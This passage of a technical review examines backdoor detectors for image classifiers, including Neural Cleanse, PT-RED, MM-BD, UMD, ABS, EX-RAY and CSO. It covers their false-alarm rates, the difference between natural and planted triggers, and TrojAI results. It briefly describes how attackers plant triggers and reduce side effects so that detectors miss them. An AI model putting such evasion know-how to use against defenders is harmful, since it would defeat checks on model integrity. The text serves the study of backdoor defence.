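Part of the excess probably comes from the way L-RED and MM-BD fit the distribution. Both leave out the largest score and then treat the rest as a complete sample, which is the shortcut PT-RED's conditional fit avoids. The size of the resulting error is easy to calculate if clean scores follow an exponential distribution, a special case of the Gamma with only one parameter, its mean. Suppose a detector estimates the mean from the nine smaller scores of a ten-class model and computes the p-value with an exponent of 10. It flags the model when the largest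 score is more than 5.28 times the average of the other nine, or 36.95% of the total. For ten independent exponential values, the chance of this is

10 × (1 − 0.3695)⁹

minus a negligible correction. That is about 16%, although the test is nominally a 5% test and the assumed family is exactly right. The true rate falls to about 8% with 43 classes and 7% with 100. A Gamma fit would give somewhat different figures, but it suffers from the same missing value.

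*No Trust Issues Here* (Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a variation of MM-BD that changes both the search and the test. It came second in the backdoor-detection task of an international contest, with an accuracy of 78% compared with about 60% for MM-BD. Its test leaves out the largest class score, fits an exponential distribution to the rest, and flags the model if the p-value of the largest score is below 0.08.

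That 0.08 is a tuned cutoff, not a false-alarm rate. Nafisi and colleagues tried every candidate distribution in the scientific computing library SciPy and kept the exponential because it best separated clean models from backdoored ones, not because it matched the scores of clean models. If the p-value refers to a single score, without an exponent for the number of classes, the test would flag about 84% of clean ten-class models whose scores were exponential. The detector may still rank models well, but its p-value no longer has its usual meaning.

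### How often these detectors flag clean models

The UMD experiments allow a direct comparison at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. Xiang, Xiong and Li trained ten clean models on each of CIFAR-10, the German traffic sign dataset and Imagenette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes). They report the share of clean models that each detector passed, which the table converts into false-alarm counts.

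| Detector | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Traffic signs (43 classes) | Imagenette (10 classes) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse*, cutoff 2 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 30 |
| PT-RED, fitted null | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 13 of 30 |
| UMD, adaptive cutoff | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 30 |

The comparison includes three more detectors, but the team set their cutoffs by hand to produce 5% false alarms, so their results on clean models only reflect that choice.

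Each cell covers ten models, so one model changes a rate by ten percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for *Neural Cleanse* on CIFAR-10 is 12% to 74%, and for PT-RED on traffic signs it is 44% to 97%. Both intervals still exclude 5%. If PT-RED's true false-alarm rate on traffic signs were 5%, the probability of it flagging eight or more of ten clean models would be less than two in a billion. UMD's record is harder to judge, because a detector with a true rate of 5% would flag at least 4 of 30 models about 6% of the time.

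The number of classes does not explain the false-alarm rates in the first row. For *Neural Cleanse*, the independent-normal formula predicts a rate of 63% on traffic signs and 21% on the other two datasets, which have ten classes each. *Neural Cleanse* flagged 1 of 10 traffic-sign models (10%) and 5 of 20 ten-class models (25%).

The second row is a bigger problem for the fitted-null approach, because PT-RED already corrects for the number of comparisons. With 43 classes it has 1,806 pairs, so it should flag a model only if fewer than 1 in 35,000 values from the fitted distribution would exceed the largest reciprocal. The verdict therefore depends on the far tail of that distribution, where a slight error in the assumed shape could easily make an ordinary pair look like a backdoor. PT-RED also had only 10 pictures per class here, compared with 100 in its original test.

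The MM-BD experiments include more clean models, but Wang and colleagues adjusted the competing detectors' thresholds to get the best overall performance from each, so the nominal 5% no longer applies. *Neural Cleanse* flagged 13 of 30 clean models for CIFAR-10, 14 of 30 for CIFAR-100, 10 of 30 for the traffic signs and 7 of 10 for TinyImageNet. PT-RED flagged 7 of 30 for CIFAR-10, 3 of 30 for CIFAR-100, 10 of 30 for the traffic signs and none of 10 for TinyImageNet. To save time, the team ran PT-RED with one search per target label on every dataset except CIFAR-10. As in the UMD table, neither detector's false-alarm rate carries over from one dataset to another.

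UMD looks best in the earlier table. Xiang, Xiong and Li ran it on the same 30 clean models at six confidence levels. The table below adds up the false alarms over the three datasets to show how well UMD is calibrated.

| Nominal false-alarm rate | False alarms expected among 30 models | False alarms observed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 | 7 |
| 20% | 6 | 6 |
| 10% | 3 | 6 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 4 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 4 |
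| 0.1% | 0.03 | 2 |

The nominal rate falls by a factor of 400, while the observed rate falls from 23% to 7%. One reason for the excess at the stricter levels is that UMD runs twice, once searching for faint patterns over the whole picture and once for patches, and flags the model if either run flags it. Two independent tests at 5% would together flag 9.75% of clean models. That accounts for some of the four false alarms at the 5% level, but not for two at the 0.1% level.

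The assumption that pattern sizes are independent normal draws fails badly here. The selected pairs are not independent, because UMD selects them for having patterns that work on one another. Under that assumption, the median of a group of three pairs would exceed UMD's cutoff for ten classes about once in a million scans.

An ablation by the same team tests the adaptive cutoff without the rest of UMD. They computed an ordinary MAD score for each of the 90 class pairs, using reciprocal sizes and without selecting a group, and flagged a model if any pair exceeded the cutoff. This version flagged all ten clean CIFAR-10 models, even at a nominal rate of 0.1%, where the cutoff is about 4.2 standard deviations. A second version, which also required a suspicious pair's pattern to work unusually well on some other pair, or vice versa, flagged six of the ten at 5% and three at 0.1%. The full method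 flagged one at each level. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from choosing which pairs to test rather than from correcting for their number.

Xiang, Xiong and Li note that a higher cutoff might still separate the clean models from the trojaned ones, but that a defender could not know it in advance. They attribute the false alarms to class pairs with natural triggers.

Wang and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme case of such a class. They trained a classifier on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, with an extra term in the training objective that rewarded a large margin for one class. The model had no backdoor and was 91.42% accurate, about the same as an ordinary one, but MM-BD flagged it with a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹. Correcting only for the number of classes would not raise that p-value above 0.05 unless the classifier had tens of billions of classes.

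## Why classes with easily triggered features cause false alarms

A special training objective made that class so easy to reach, but ordinary training on ordinary pictures also produces easy classes. If only a small detail separates two classes, adding a pattern with that detail to an image of one class may be enough to make the classifier assign it to the other. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples.

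One example is model #123 from the second round of TrojAI, where the models classify synthetic traffic signs, most of them a coloured shape with a symbol in the middle. The model is clean, but two of its classes are blue octagons that differ only in the small central symbol. Liu and colleagues scanned it with ABS, which examines the behaviour of internal neurons to narrow down the possible target labels before it searches for a patch. For this pair of classes, ABS found a small patch that resembles the second sign's symbol. The search worked correctly, since that symbol is the smallest change that turns one sign into the other, but both ABS and *Neural Cleanse* reported the model as trojaned.

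The other example is a clean ImageNet classifier that anyone can download. A 25 × 25 pixel patch in the top left corner makes it label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, which are small songbirds. The patch shows recognisable parts of a junco, such as the eyes and beak.

Both examples involve a single pair of classes. Many of TrojAI's backdoors work on only one source class, so its scanners had to search each pair of classes separately, and one pair of similar classes is enough to cause a false alarm. A pattern that sends pictures from every class to the target class needs a stronger feature, but such features also exist. The natural trigger that Tao and colleagues found in VGG16 redirects almost 94% of all validation pictures.

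A patch can also change the label by suppressing a strong feature of the original class, without adding much of the new one. Liu and colleagues found many such cases. In one clean model, two signs look so alike, even in their central symbols, that small, apparently arbitrary marks are enough to make the model classify one as the other.

The recovered pattern can't show whether someone planted it, because natural and planted triggers have the same geometry. Wang, Ding and colleagues, in *Training with More Confidence*, illustrate this with a picture of three pixels, x, y and z. Setting z to a fixed value moves every such picture onto the same plane. If the classifier gives the whole plane one label, that value is a trigger, whatever the cause. Poisoned training data can have this effect, but so can clean data in which a strong pattern goes with one label. Training is also partly random, so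 the same data can produce a trigger in one run and not in another.

### Each label has its own typical norm

The anomaly index and the fitted null distributions both treat the scores within a clean model as draws from one distribution. A simple model shows why this goes wrong. Take many clean classifiers trained for the same task, and write n(m,i) for the trigger norm of label i in classifier m. Then let

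log n(m,i) = a(m) + b(i) + e(m,i)

The model effect a(m) raises or lowers all of one classifier's norms, for example because of its architecture. The label effect b(i) is label i's usual position relative to the other labels, and it is the same across classifiers. The noise e(m,i) covers everything else, including the random initialization of training, the clean images used for the scan and randomness in the search. A backdoor subtracts an amount d from the target label's log norm. Logarithms suit the problem because these effects more naturally change a norm by a proportion than by a fixed number of pixels.

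Subtracting the classifier's median log norm removes a(m), which is the advantage of comparing labels within one model. The index normally uses the norms themselves, but a factor common to all labels cancels there too. The label effect remains in both versions. Suppose a clean label has an effect of −0.8, so its norm is typically 45% of the median. An ordinary label, with an effect of zero, reaches the same norm if a backdoor with d = 0.8 targets it, so the index has the same expected value in both cases.

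Suppose a classifier has 43 labels, and the standard deviation is 0.2 for the label effects and 0.1 for the noise, or 0.22 combined. The easy label's index, calculated on log norms, then averages 0.8/0.22, or about 3.6. This is above 3.04, the cutoff that should limit false alarms to 5% with 43 labels. Noise moves the easy label's index by only about 0.45 from one training run to the next, so that label alone crosses the cutoff in about 89% of clean classifiers, ignoring errors in estimating the median and the spread.

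The same fault also hides backdoors. Suppose an attacker targets a label with an effect of +0.4, which usually needs a pattern about 1.5 times as large as the median. A backdoor with d = 0.8 lowers that +0.4 to −0.4, which gives an index of about 1.8. This is below even the old cutoff of 2, so the scan misses the backdoor even though the norm is eight noise standard deviations below that label's usual value.

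Calculating tail probabilities more accurately doesn't solve the problem. Even if the defender knew the combined distribution of label effects and noise exactly, including the far tail, the p-value would only be the chance that the easiest of 43 randomly drawn labels is at least this easy. Over many unrelated tasks, the test would flag 5% of clean classifiers. But the false alarms would be concentrated in tasks with a very easy class, where nearly every clean classifier would fail. A defender usually scans a model for one particular task, and the false alarm rate for that task can be far above 5%.

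Raising the cutoff until the easy class passes also means missing any backdoor that makes an ordinary label equally easy to trigger. Telling the two cases apart requires b(i), which can't be determined from a single classifier because the classifier gives only one norm per label.

The model assigns each effect to a single label, but in a pairwise search the effect belongs to a pair of classes, as with the two octagons, and a classifier with many classes has many pairs that might be unusually close. The model also assumes that label effects persist between classifiers. Tao and colleagues give some support for this, because they identify dataset composition as the main cause of natural triggers. But they found that architecture and training procedure also matter, so part of the effect probably changes when the defender moves to a different kind of network.

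### How many clean models scanners flag

Liu and colleagues write that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in TrojAI's second round had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. ABS flagged nearly the same share, 218 clean models (39%), when they limited it to patterns of 900 pixels, so the 40% figure probably depends on that scanner and that limit. *Neural Cleanse* flagged 332 of the same clean models (60%) and caught roughly two thirds of the trojaned models it scanned.

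A stricter limit on pattern size would have reduced the false alarms, but the planted triggers varied too much in size. In the 276 models with polygon triggers, the triggers ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit for ABS from 400 to 3,200 pixels, enough to include all of these triggers, false alarms rose steeply, to more than 400 of the 552 clean models (over 70%).

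The same trade-off appears in their other tests of ABS:

| Models and type of backdoor | Largest pattern allowed | Trojaned models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2, polygons | 900 pixels | 254 of 276 | 218 of 552 |
| TrojAI round 3, polygons | 1,600 pixels | 235 of 252 | 208 of 504 |
| TrojAI round 4, polygons | 1,200 pixels | 137 of 143 | 355 of 504 |
| CIFAR-10, reflections of another picture | 256 pixels | 5 of 5 | 17 of 20 |
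| CIFAR-10, mixtures of two ordinary classes | 600 pixels | 5 of 5 | 20 of 20 |
| ImageNet, large patches hidden during training | 4,000 pixels | 6 of 6 | 16 of 17 |

The last three rows concern attacks with large triggers, which a scanner can find only if it allows large patterns. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 1,024 pixels, so a limit of 600 lets the pattern cover more than half of it. Unsurprisingly, every clean model failed. The patterns from clean models often looked like the class they made the model predict. One for the deer class resembled antlers, and the middle of one for the jeans class resembled a pair of trousers.

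The TrojAI rows also reflect changes in the contest. After the trouble with natural triggers in round 2, the organisers introduced adversarial training in round 3, hoping that training classifiers on pictures altered to mislead them would move the classes further apart. ABS then raised fewer false alarms at comparable size limits, though still many when the limit was generous. In round 4, the organisers cut the supply of clean pictures from 10–20 to 2–5, and the false-alarm rate rose to 70%. The extra alarms come from the small sample rather than the classes, because it is easy to find a meaningless pattern that happens to work on a handful of pictures.

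*TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) attributes false alarms more to the search for triggers, which can stop at one of a deep network's many local minima. Among the patterns recovered from one clean and one backdoored traffic-sign classifier, the misleading ones were scattered across the picture, very large, or compact but placed over the sign itself. *Neural Cleanse* also wrongly flagged a clean traffic-sign classifier in *TABOR*'s tests.

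These three kinds of pattern affect the anomaly index differently. A very large pattern can't trigger an alarm on its own label, because the rule flags only small norms. A compact pattern that covers the number on a speed-limit sign can trigger one, and it is small because of how the classes differ. Poor local minima would mostly add to the noise term in the model above, while covering patterns would contribute to the label effect. Guo and colleagues accept that some of the misleading patterns do fool the classifier, and describe them as triggers of naturally existing backdoors.

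### The TrojAI study of natural vulnerabilities

If natural triggers cause the false alarms, the clean models that detectors wrongly flag should be easier to attack than other clean models. TrojAI's evaluators tested this, and Reese and colleagues report the results. The evaluators first took the best entry from each team and selected as candidates the clean models that at least half of these entries wrongly flagged.

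Candidates made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models in most of the twelve rounds examined. Among the image-classification rounds, round 1 had 7 candidates among 50 clean models, round 2 had 2 among 72, round 3 had 11 among 144, round 4 had 6 among 144 and round 11 had 1 among 108.

The 3% in round 2 and the 40% from *EX-RAY* measure different things. ABS flagged 40% on its own, with a deliberately generous size limit. The round 2 candidates are models that the best entries from several teams all got wrong, and teams had tuned those entries and often added filters against false alarms. Few shared errors are therefore compatible with many natural triggers.

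Next, the evaluators checked whether the candidates had anything in common by comparing them on each training setting with 10,000 random, equally sized groups of models. In round 4, only the strength of adversarial training stood out, and it tended to be higher among the candidates. This is odd because the organisers had introduced adversarial training to suppress natural triggers. Both findings could be true, since one compares whole rounds and the other compares models within a round, but neither isolates the effect of adversarial training. In three of the text rounds, the candidates came disproportionately from one or two source datasets. That would fit a dataset effect, but the detectors may instead have performed poorly on unfamiliar data. The evaluators also tested each setting separately at the 95% level, so a few would have stood out by chance.

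They then attacked the round 11 models directly. These models classify traffic signs on street backgrounds in 256 × 256 pixel images. The team optimised patches of three sizes for both clean and trojaned models, placing them either in the background or on the sign. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, like the triggers that TrojAI had planted. The team attacked each model five times for each combination of size and position, choosing the source class at random each time.

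Large patches worked well on both clean and trojaned models. Small patches on the sign had success rates above 80% only on trojaned models, and many of these attacks had reproduced the planted backdoor. Among the successful attacks that started from a backdoor's source class, 73% led to the attacker's target label. After the team removed every patch that shared a source or target label with a planted trigger, success rates looked much the same for clean and trojaned models. No remaining small patch on a sign exceeded 80%, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

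The team also replaced the optimised patches with black squares, random noise or an unfamiliar traffic sign. At the smallest size, patches of noise or unfamiliar signs placed on the original sign almost always succeeded less than 10% of the time. Black squares sometimes did better, presumably because they covered something important. Optimised patches did best throughout, so the vulnerability depends on what the patch contains.

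Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities are weaker than planted triggers and did not appear to distort the contest's results. The round 11 evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. A scanner's verdict depends on the easiest label or pair in the model, but attacking five randomly chosen source classes mostly measures how vulnerable a typical class is. Such an attack on model #123 could easily have missed the two octagons. Round 11 also offered little chance of finding a link between natural vulnerabilities and false alarms, because only one of its 108 clean models was a candidate.

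The evaluators proposed a score for vulnerability, based on how much a classifier's error rate for a class changes when an incidental property of the picture changes. They tried the score on a classifier of satellite photographs, where the error rate for military facilities changed sharply for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. They did not calculate the correlation between vulnerability and detectors' false-alarm rates, leaving that to future work. In their closing chapter, Reese and colleagues write that the programme overcame the problem of natural vulnerabilities, but they also list a reliable way to separate these vulnerabilities from trojans among the tasks still to be done.

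### A useful warning or a false accusation

In all these counts, an alarm over a natural trigger is an error. Tao and colleagues consider natural triggers as dangerous as planted ones. Natural triggers can also be smaller, which makes them harder to notice. Tao and colleagues would therefore count many of these alarms as discoveries. By this standard, existing scanners raise too few alarms. Tao and colleagues found 315 natural backdoors in their 56 normally trained models with their own detectors, while scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65.

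Liu and colleagues argue that a model's creator should not be blamed for a natural trigger that arises because two kinds of bird look alike. They compare backdoor scanners with virus scanners, which are useful only if false warnings are rare. The two cases also call for different responses, since a user can keep a model with a natural trigger and take precautions, but should discard a sabotaged one.

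Guo and colleagues exclude natural triggers for two other reasons, from the US Army Research Office's 2019 announcement of TrojAI. Natural triggers tend to be less reliable in the physical world, and conventional defensive training removes them more easily than planted ones. The patch attacks on round 11 are consistent with the first reason, at least for adversarially trained traffic-sign models. The VGG16 patch shows that the first reason doesn't hold for every classifier, although that test used digital pictures.

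Later experiments are evidence against the second reason. Liu and colleagues tried to repair five clean and five trojaned CIFAR-10 models by training them to ignore the patterns a scanner had found. The average pattern needed to fool the trojaned models grew from 19 to 97 pixels, and accuracy fell by 1 percentage point. For the clean models, the pattern grew only from 25.8 to 60.2 pixels, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. In *Training with More Confidence*, Wang and colleagues tested a training method meant to prevent both planted and natural triggers. On average, it made planted triggers 54.83 times less successful than in undefended models, but natural ones only 1.75 times less successful. A feature that distinguishes two classes is hard to remove because the classifier relies on it to tell them apart.

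The two sides disagree more about what an alarm should mean than about the facts. For a buyer who suspects the supplier, an easily triggered class is evidence of tampering only if clean models for that task rarely have one. Some attacks blur the distinction between natural and planted triggers. Guo and colleagues describe one that finds a natural trigger in a clean model and then retrains the model to strengthen that trigger.

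Liu and colleagues suggest that developers publish measures of how similar a model's classes are, so that users know where to expect natural triggers. A buyer would have to check these figures independently, since a supplier who had planted a backdoor could explain it away by listing the target label as a class with natural triggers.

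## Corrections that discount a class's own features

A defender can't tell from a single classifier's trigger norms which labels are naturally easy to reach. But the defender also has some clean pictures, and can use them to find which classes the model already mixes up and which internal features it uses to tell classes apart. Several detectors use this information to discount the part of a pattern that comes from the classes' own features, without needing another model for comparison.

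### Pairs that the classifier already confuses

PT-RED's search starts with no perturbation and stops once 80% of the source class's pictures are classified as the target class. If the classifier already mistakes 10% of cats for dogs, the search for that pair starts at 10% and finishes with a smaller perturbation. Xiang and colleagues estimate how large a perturbation would cause the initial confusion, then add that amount to the size the search found.

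The estimate comes from the record of the search. After each step τ, the detector notes the size d(τ) of the perturbation and the share ρ(τ) of source pictures that now go to the target. It shifts all the sizes by an amount d₀ and fits a polynomial through the origin, since a perturbation of size zero should cause no confusion. It chooses d₀ and the coefficients a₁ to a_M together to minimise

Σ_τ [ Σ_m a_m · (d(τ) + d₀)^m − ρ(τ) ]²

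The corrected size is the final size plus d₀, and its reciprocal goes into the usual p-value test. Pairs with no initial confusion keep their original size. Xiang and colleagues used a third-order polynomial, and orders 2, 4 and 5 gave similar results.

In the simplest case, the share rises in a straight line, say from 10% with no perturbation to 80% at a size of 0.7. Then d₀ is 0.1 and the corrected size is 0.8, an increase of one seventh. On a straight line, the correction doubles the size only if the classifier sends 40% of the source class to that one wrong label with no perturbation, an error rate most buyers would reject. A curve that starts flat would produce a larger correction.

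The correction improved PT-RED's detection of backdoors. Among 25 models with a four-pixel backdoor, PT-RED caught 24 with the correction and 23 without it at a p-value cutoff of 0.05, and 24 with it and 21 without it at 0.01. This is plausibly because the correction moves naturally confused pairs out of the tail of the fitted distribution, which makes a real backdoor stand out more. The experiments can't show whether the correction also prevents false alarms, because PT-RED flagged none of the 25 clean CIFAR-10 models even without it.

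Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that two classes can be very similar without being confused. The two blue octagons from TrojAI are probably such a case. A classifier that identifies the central symbol correctly won't confuse them, so there is no confusion to correct for, but a small patch over the symbol is enough to change its prediction. Rare confusions are also hard to measure. If the classifier confuses a pair 1% of the time, a sample of ten clean pictures will contain no errors 90% of the time.

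### Exchanging features between two classes

*EX-RAY* examines the features behind the classifier's decisions instead of its errors. It takes a trigger that another scanner has found for source class V and target class T, plus a few clean images of both classes, and checks whether the trigger consists of the same features that normally distinguish V from T. Liu and colleagues call the method symmetric feature differencing.

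Let g be the part of the network up to a chosen layer and h the rest, so that the classifier computes h(g(x)). At that layer, the network represents a picture as a stack of feature maps, each of which records where some feature appears. A mask M assigns every map a number between 0 and 1. For a source picture x_V and a target picture x_T, the mask must satisfy two conditions:

h(M · g(x_T) + (1 − M) · g(x_V)) = T

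h(M · g(x_V) + (1 − M) · g(x_T)) = V

The first condition is that the network must classify the source picture as T after the masked maps from the target picture are copied into it. The second condition applies to the opposite exchange, from source to target. The search starts with a mask of all ones, which satisfies both conditions because it exchanges everything, and then looks for the mask with the smallest sum that still satisfies them. To save time, it pairs pictures from the two classes at random instead of trying every combination.

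EX-RAY runs this search twice. The mask M₁ separates the source class from the target class, and M₂ separates the source pictures from the same pictures with the trigger stamped on them. The trigger counts as natural if

sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β · min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂))

where min(M₁, M₂) takes the smaller value for each map and β is 0.8 by default. Take an invented layer with five maps and M₁ = (1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0). If M₂ is (1, 0.9, 0, 0, 0.3), the overlap is 1.9 and the smaller mask sums to 2.2. The ratio is 0.86, so the trigger is natural. If M₂ is (0, 0.4, 0, 1, 1), the overlap is 0.4 out of 2.4 and EX-RAY treats the trigger as planted.

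With so few images, the search can return two different masks that have the same effect. EX-RAY therefore also swaps the two masks and classifies the trigger as natural if the swap still changes more than 80% of the predictions in both directions. It labels a model clean if every trigger the scanner found is natural.

The exchange has to work both ways because some natural triggers only suppress features of the source class. In one clean model from TrojAI's third round, the trigger was natural, but the one-way masks shared only one map, while the two-way masks overlapped heavily. On the polygon backdoors of round 2, a one-way version left the same 19 false alarms as the full method but detected 157 trojaned models instead of 198.

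Measuring the plain distance between activations is simpler but doesn't work. If a natural trigger carries the target class's features, pictures stamped with it should produce activations close to those of target pictures. But the distance was 0.74 in the clean octagon model and only 0.59 in a trojaned model. Liu and colleagues explain that a plain distance ignores which features matter for the decision.

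The next table shows how EX-RAY affects ABS. In the filter backdoors, the trigger is a photo filter applied to the whole picture, and ABS searches for a similar transformation instead of a patch.

| Models and type of backdoor | Trojaned models flagged, before and after | Clean models flagged, before and after | False alarms removed | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2, polygons | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 91% | 22% |
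| TrojAI round 2, filters | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 | 89% | 22% |
| TrojAI round 3, polygons | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 | 78% | 15% |
| TrojAI round 3, filters | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 | 88% | 30% |
| TrojAI round 4, polygons | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 | 85% | 23% |
| TrojAI round 4, filters | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 | 88% | 27% |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 → 7 of 7 | 7 → 0 of 17 | 100% | 0% |

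EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms but also lost up to 30% of the detections. These losses add to the backdoors that ABS had already missed, so in the filter row for round 3 the detection rate fell from 85% to 59%. The false-alarm rates also understate the rate for a defender who scans for both polygons and filters, because either search can raise an alarm. At least one search would have flagged 6% to 9% of the clean models in round 2 and 11% to 20% in round 4, depending on how much their alarms overlap.

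ABS alone flagged nearly every clean model in the tests on attacks with very large triggers. Adding EX-RAY cut these false alarms from 17 to 3 of 20 clean models for reflections, from 20 to 4 of 20 for mixtures of two classes, and from 16 to 3 of 17 for hidden patches. It wrongly cleared only one of the 16 trojaned models.

EX-RAY also improved other scanners. For *Neural Cleanse*, it cut false alarms on the round 2 models from 332 to 73 of 552 and detections from 180 to 127, raising accuracy from 48% to 73%. Liu and colleagues also tested two versions of a scanner from SRI, another TrojAI team. With a simple cutoff on SRI's recovered triggers, false alarms fell from 272 to 97, and detections fell by 32%, from 164 to 112. SRI's full system, which includes a classifier trained on 800 labelled models, had only 17 false alarms among 158 clean models without EX-RAY. Adding EX-RAY removed 8 of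 them but lost one detection.

EX-RAY needs no training, but its best-known results relied on labelled models. On TrojAI's hidden test models, it raised the AUC of ABS from 74% to 89% in round 2, from 82% to 90% in round 3 and from 55% to 90% in round 4. For these entries, Liu and colleagues tuned the size limit, β and other settings on the labelled training models. The results also depend on the choice of layer. On the round 2 polygons, the second-to-last convolutional layer gave the results in the table. The last layer left 6 false alarms and 141 detections, and a middle layer left 54 false alarms and 215 detections. Choosing a layer therefore trades detections against false alarms, much as choosing a cutoff does, and a defender without labelled models can't see that trade-off.

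### Patterns that work on other pairs

UMD tests whether the pattern found for one pair of classes also works on other pairs, without using internal features. Xiang, Xiong and Li designed it for attacks in which a single trigger has several targets, for example making the classifier label cats as ships and horses as frogs. If the search recovers that trigger from the cat and ship classes, the same pattern should also make the classifier label horses as frogs. There is no reason to expect this of a natural pattern that gets cats labeled as ships by adding parts of a ship.

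The transferability from pair a to pair b is the share of images from b's source class that the classifier assigns to b's target class when the pattern found for a is applied to them. Ten classes give 90 pairs and 8,010 transferabilities, while 43 classes give about 3.3 million transferabilities. Computing each one takes only a few runs of the classifier and no new search.

Xiang, Xiong and Li prove that the transferability from one backdoor pair to another is at least as high as from a backdoor pair to an ordinary one. The proof assumes an attack that always succeeds and a search that finds the best possible trigger. It doesn't rule out high transferability between ordinary pairs, so the evidence that the method works on clean models comes from experiments.

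UMD looks for a group of pairs whose patterns work on one another but not on the rest. It scores a group by subtracting one number from another:

- For every pair in the group, it averages the transferability to and from the other members, and takes the lowest of these averages.
- For every pair outside the group, it averages the transferability from the group's members, and subtracts the highest of these averages.

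The search starts with two pairs that transfer well, adds the pair that gives the best score at each step, and then keeps the group size with the highest score. Each source class can appear only once, because one trigger can't send the same picture to two labels. The score is the weakest member's average minus the most susceptible outsider's, so averages of 90% and 20% give a score of 0.7. Without the subtraction, the search would tend to stop at the two pairs with the highest mutual transferability.

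This procedure returns a group for every model, even a clean one, so UMD then tests whether the group's patterns are abnormally small, using the cutoff that adapts to the number of pairs. The test uses the group's median, so a single natural trigger in the group can't cause an alarm.

An ablation measures how much the grouping contributes, using ten clean CIFAR-10 models and 40 trojaned ones with two to ten backdoor pairs each. The last column gives the average share of those pairs that each version identified.

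| Version | Clean models passed | Trojaned models flagged | Backdoor pairs identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MAD test on the norms of all pairs | 0 of 10 | 40 of 40 | 85% |
| Transferability as a secondary statistic | 4 of 10 | 40 of 40 | 63% |
| Full method with grouping | 9 of 10 | 38 of 40 | 90% |

The plain test flagged every model, so its perfect detection rate doesn't show that it can tell backdoored models from clean ones. Ten clean models are too few to pin down the full method's false-alarm rate, since the 95% confidence interval for the share of clean models it passes runs from 55% to nearly 100%. But its improvement over the plain test is far too large to be due to chance.

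Transferability removes natural triggers specific to one pair, such as a patch that turns one octagon into another, but it protects much less against a natural trigger that works on a whole class. The natural trigger in VGG16, for example, would transfer very well between pairs that share its target label, and UMD would probably group those pairs together as it does for an ordinary backdoor with one target.

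Xiang, Xiong and Li note a related problem when the search uses many pictures. Its patterns then tend to contain general features of the target class, which transfer between ordinary pairs, especially those with the same target. They suggest starting with about 15 pictures per class and halving the number while too many transferabilities are high. Other detectors, by contrast, tend to raise more false alarms when they have few pictures.

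UMD also needs a backdoor that covers more than one pair of source and target classes. It still detected 8 of 10 models in which the attacker had chosen a single pair, because such triggers usually work on other source classes too, a side effect known as collateral damage. It detected 6 of 10 models with a clean-label backdoor, for which the attacker poisons training images without changing their labels.

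An attacker can reduce collateral damage by stamping the trigger on pictures from other classes and leaving their labels correct, which teaches the model to ignore the trigger there. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) tested such an attack in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. With a single altered pixel as the trigger, it reduced collateral damage from 36% to 4%, while the backdoor still worked 92% of the time on its source class. Nobody appears to have tried UMD against this attack, but it removes the side effect UMD depends on in the single-pair case.

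### Searching away from the class's own features

All the methods so far leave the search unrestricted and evaluate the result afterwards. Yang and colleagues instead restrict the search to avoid the features of the class being tested. They reason that an untouched class's score comes entirely from its own features, while part of a target label's score comes from the trigger. Excluding the class's own features should therefore make the scores of untouched classes collapse but preserve most of the trigger's contribution.

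This works exactly in a linear classifier. The score for class k is w_k · y, where y is the input, and common training methods make w_k a weighted sum of the class's training pictures. If the search can only use directions perpendicular to all the clean pictures of class k, then w_k · y is zero for an untouched class. The target class's weights also include poisoned pictures, and any part of these outside the span of the clean ones still gives a positive score. There must be fewer linearly independent clean pictures than input dimensions, because otherwise no perpendicular direction is left to search.

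A deep network needs an approximation, which Yang and colleagues call class subspace orthogonalization (CSO). First, a handful of clean pictures of class k serve to learn a mask v_k over the features g(x) of the last convolutional layer. The mask minimises the sum over those pictures of

L(h(v_k · g(x)), k) − L(h((1 − v_k) · g(x)), k)

where L is the cross-entropy loss. The first term keeps the features that are enough to recognise the class, and the second makes sure that the remaining features are not. The scanner then adds a penalty to its search for class t. For a candidate input z, the penalty is

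C_t(z) = average over clean pictures x of class t of max(0, cos(g(z), v_t · g(x)))

The cosine is 1 if the candidate's features point in the same direction as the class's own features and 0 if they are perpendicular. Negative values count as zero, so the search gains nothing by moving in the opposite direction. In *Neural Cleanse*, for example, the search now minimises

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + size of the trigger + μ · C_t(x′)

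with the penalty averaged over the stamped pictures x′. Yang and colleagues made the same change to PT-RED, to MM-BD and to a variant of MM-BD that looks for the highest raw score instead of the largest margin. They set μ so that the penalty roughly balanced the rest of the objective, which meant 0.01 for *Neural Cleanse*, 0.1 for PT-RED and 400 for MM-BD. The outlier tests stayed the same.

Each scanner was run five times on every model, with ten clean models trained per dataset and ten trojaned models per attack. The next table gives detection rates averaged over seven or eight attacks that send every class to one target class. A detection counts only if the scanner also identifies the right target class.

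| Scanner and dataset | False-alarm rate, without and with CSO | Average detection rate, without and with CSO |
|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse*, CIFAR-10 | 28% → 30% | 55% → 69% |
| *Neural Cleanse*, traffic signs | 38% → 26% | 64% → 73% |
| *Neural Cleanse*, TinyImageNet (40 classes) | 90% → 72% | 58% → 64% |
| PT-RED, CIFAR-10 | 38% → 28% | 45% → 56% |
| PT-RED, traffic signs | 58% → 34% | 60% → 70% |
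| PT-RED, TinyImageNet | 0% → 0% | 43% → 61% |
| MM-BD, CIFAR-10 | 14% → 4% | 72% → 85% |
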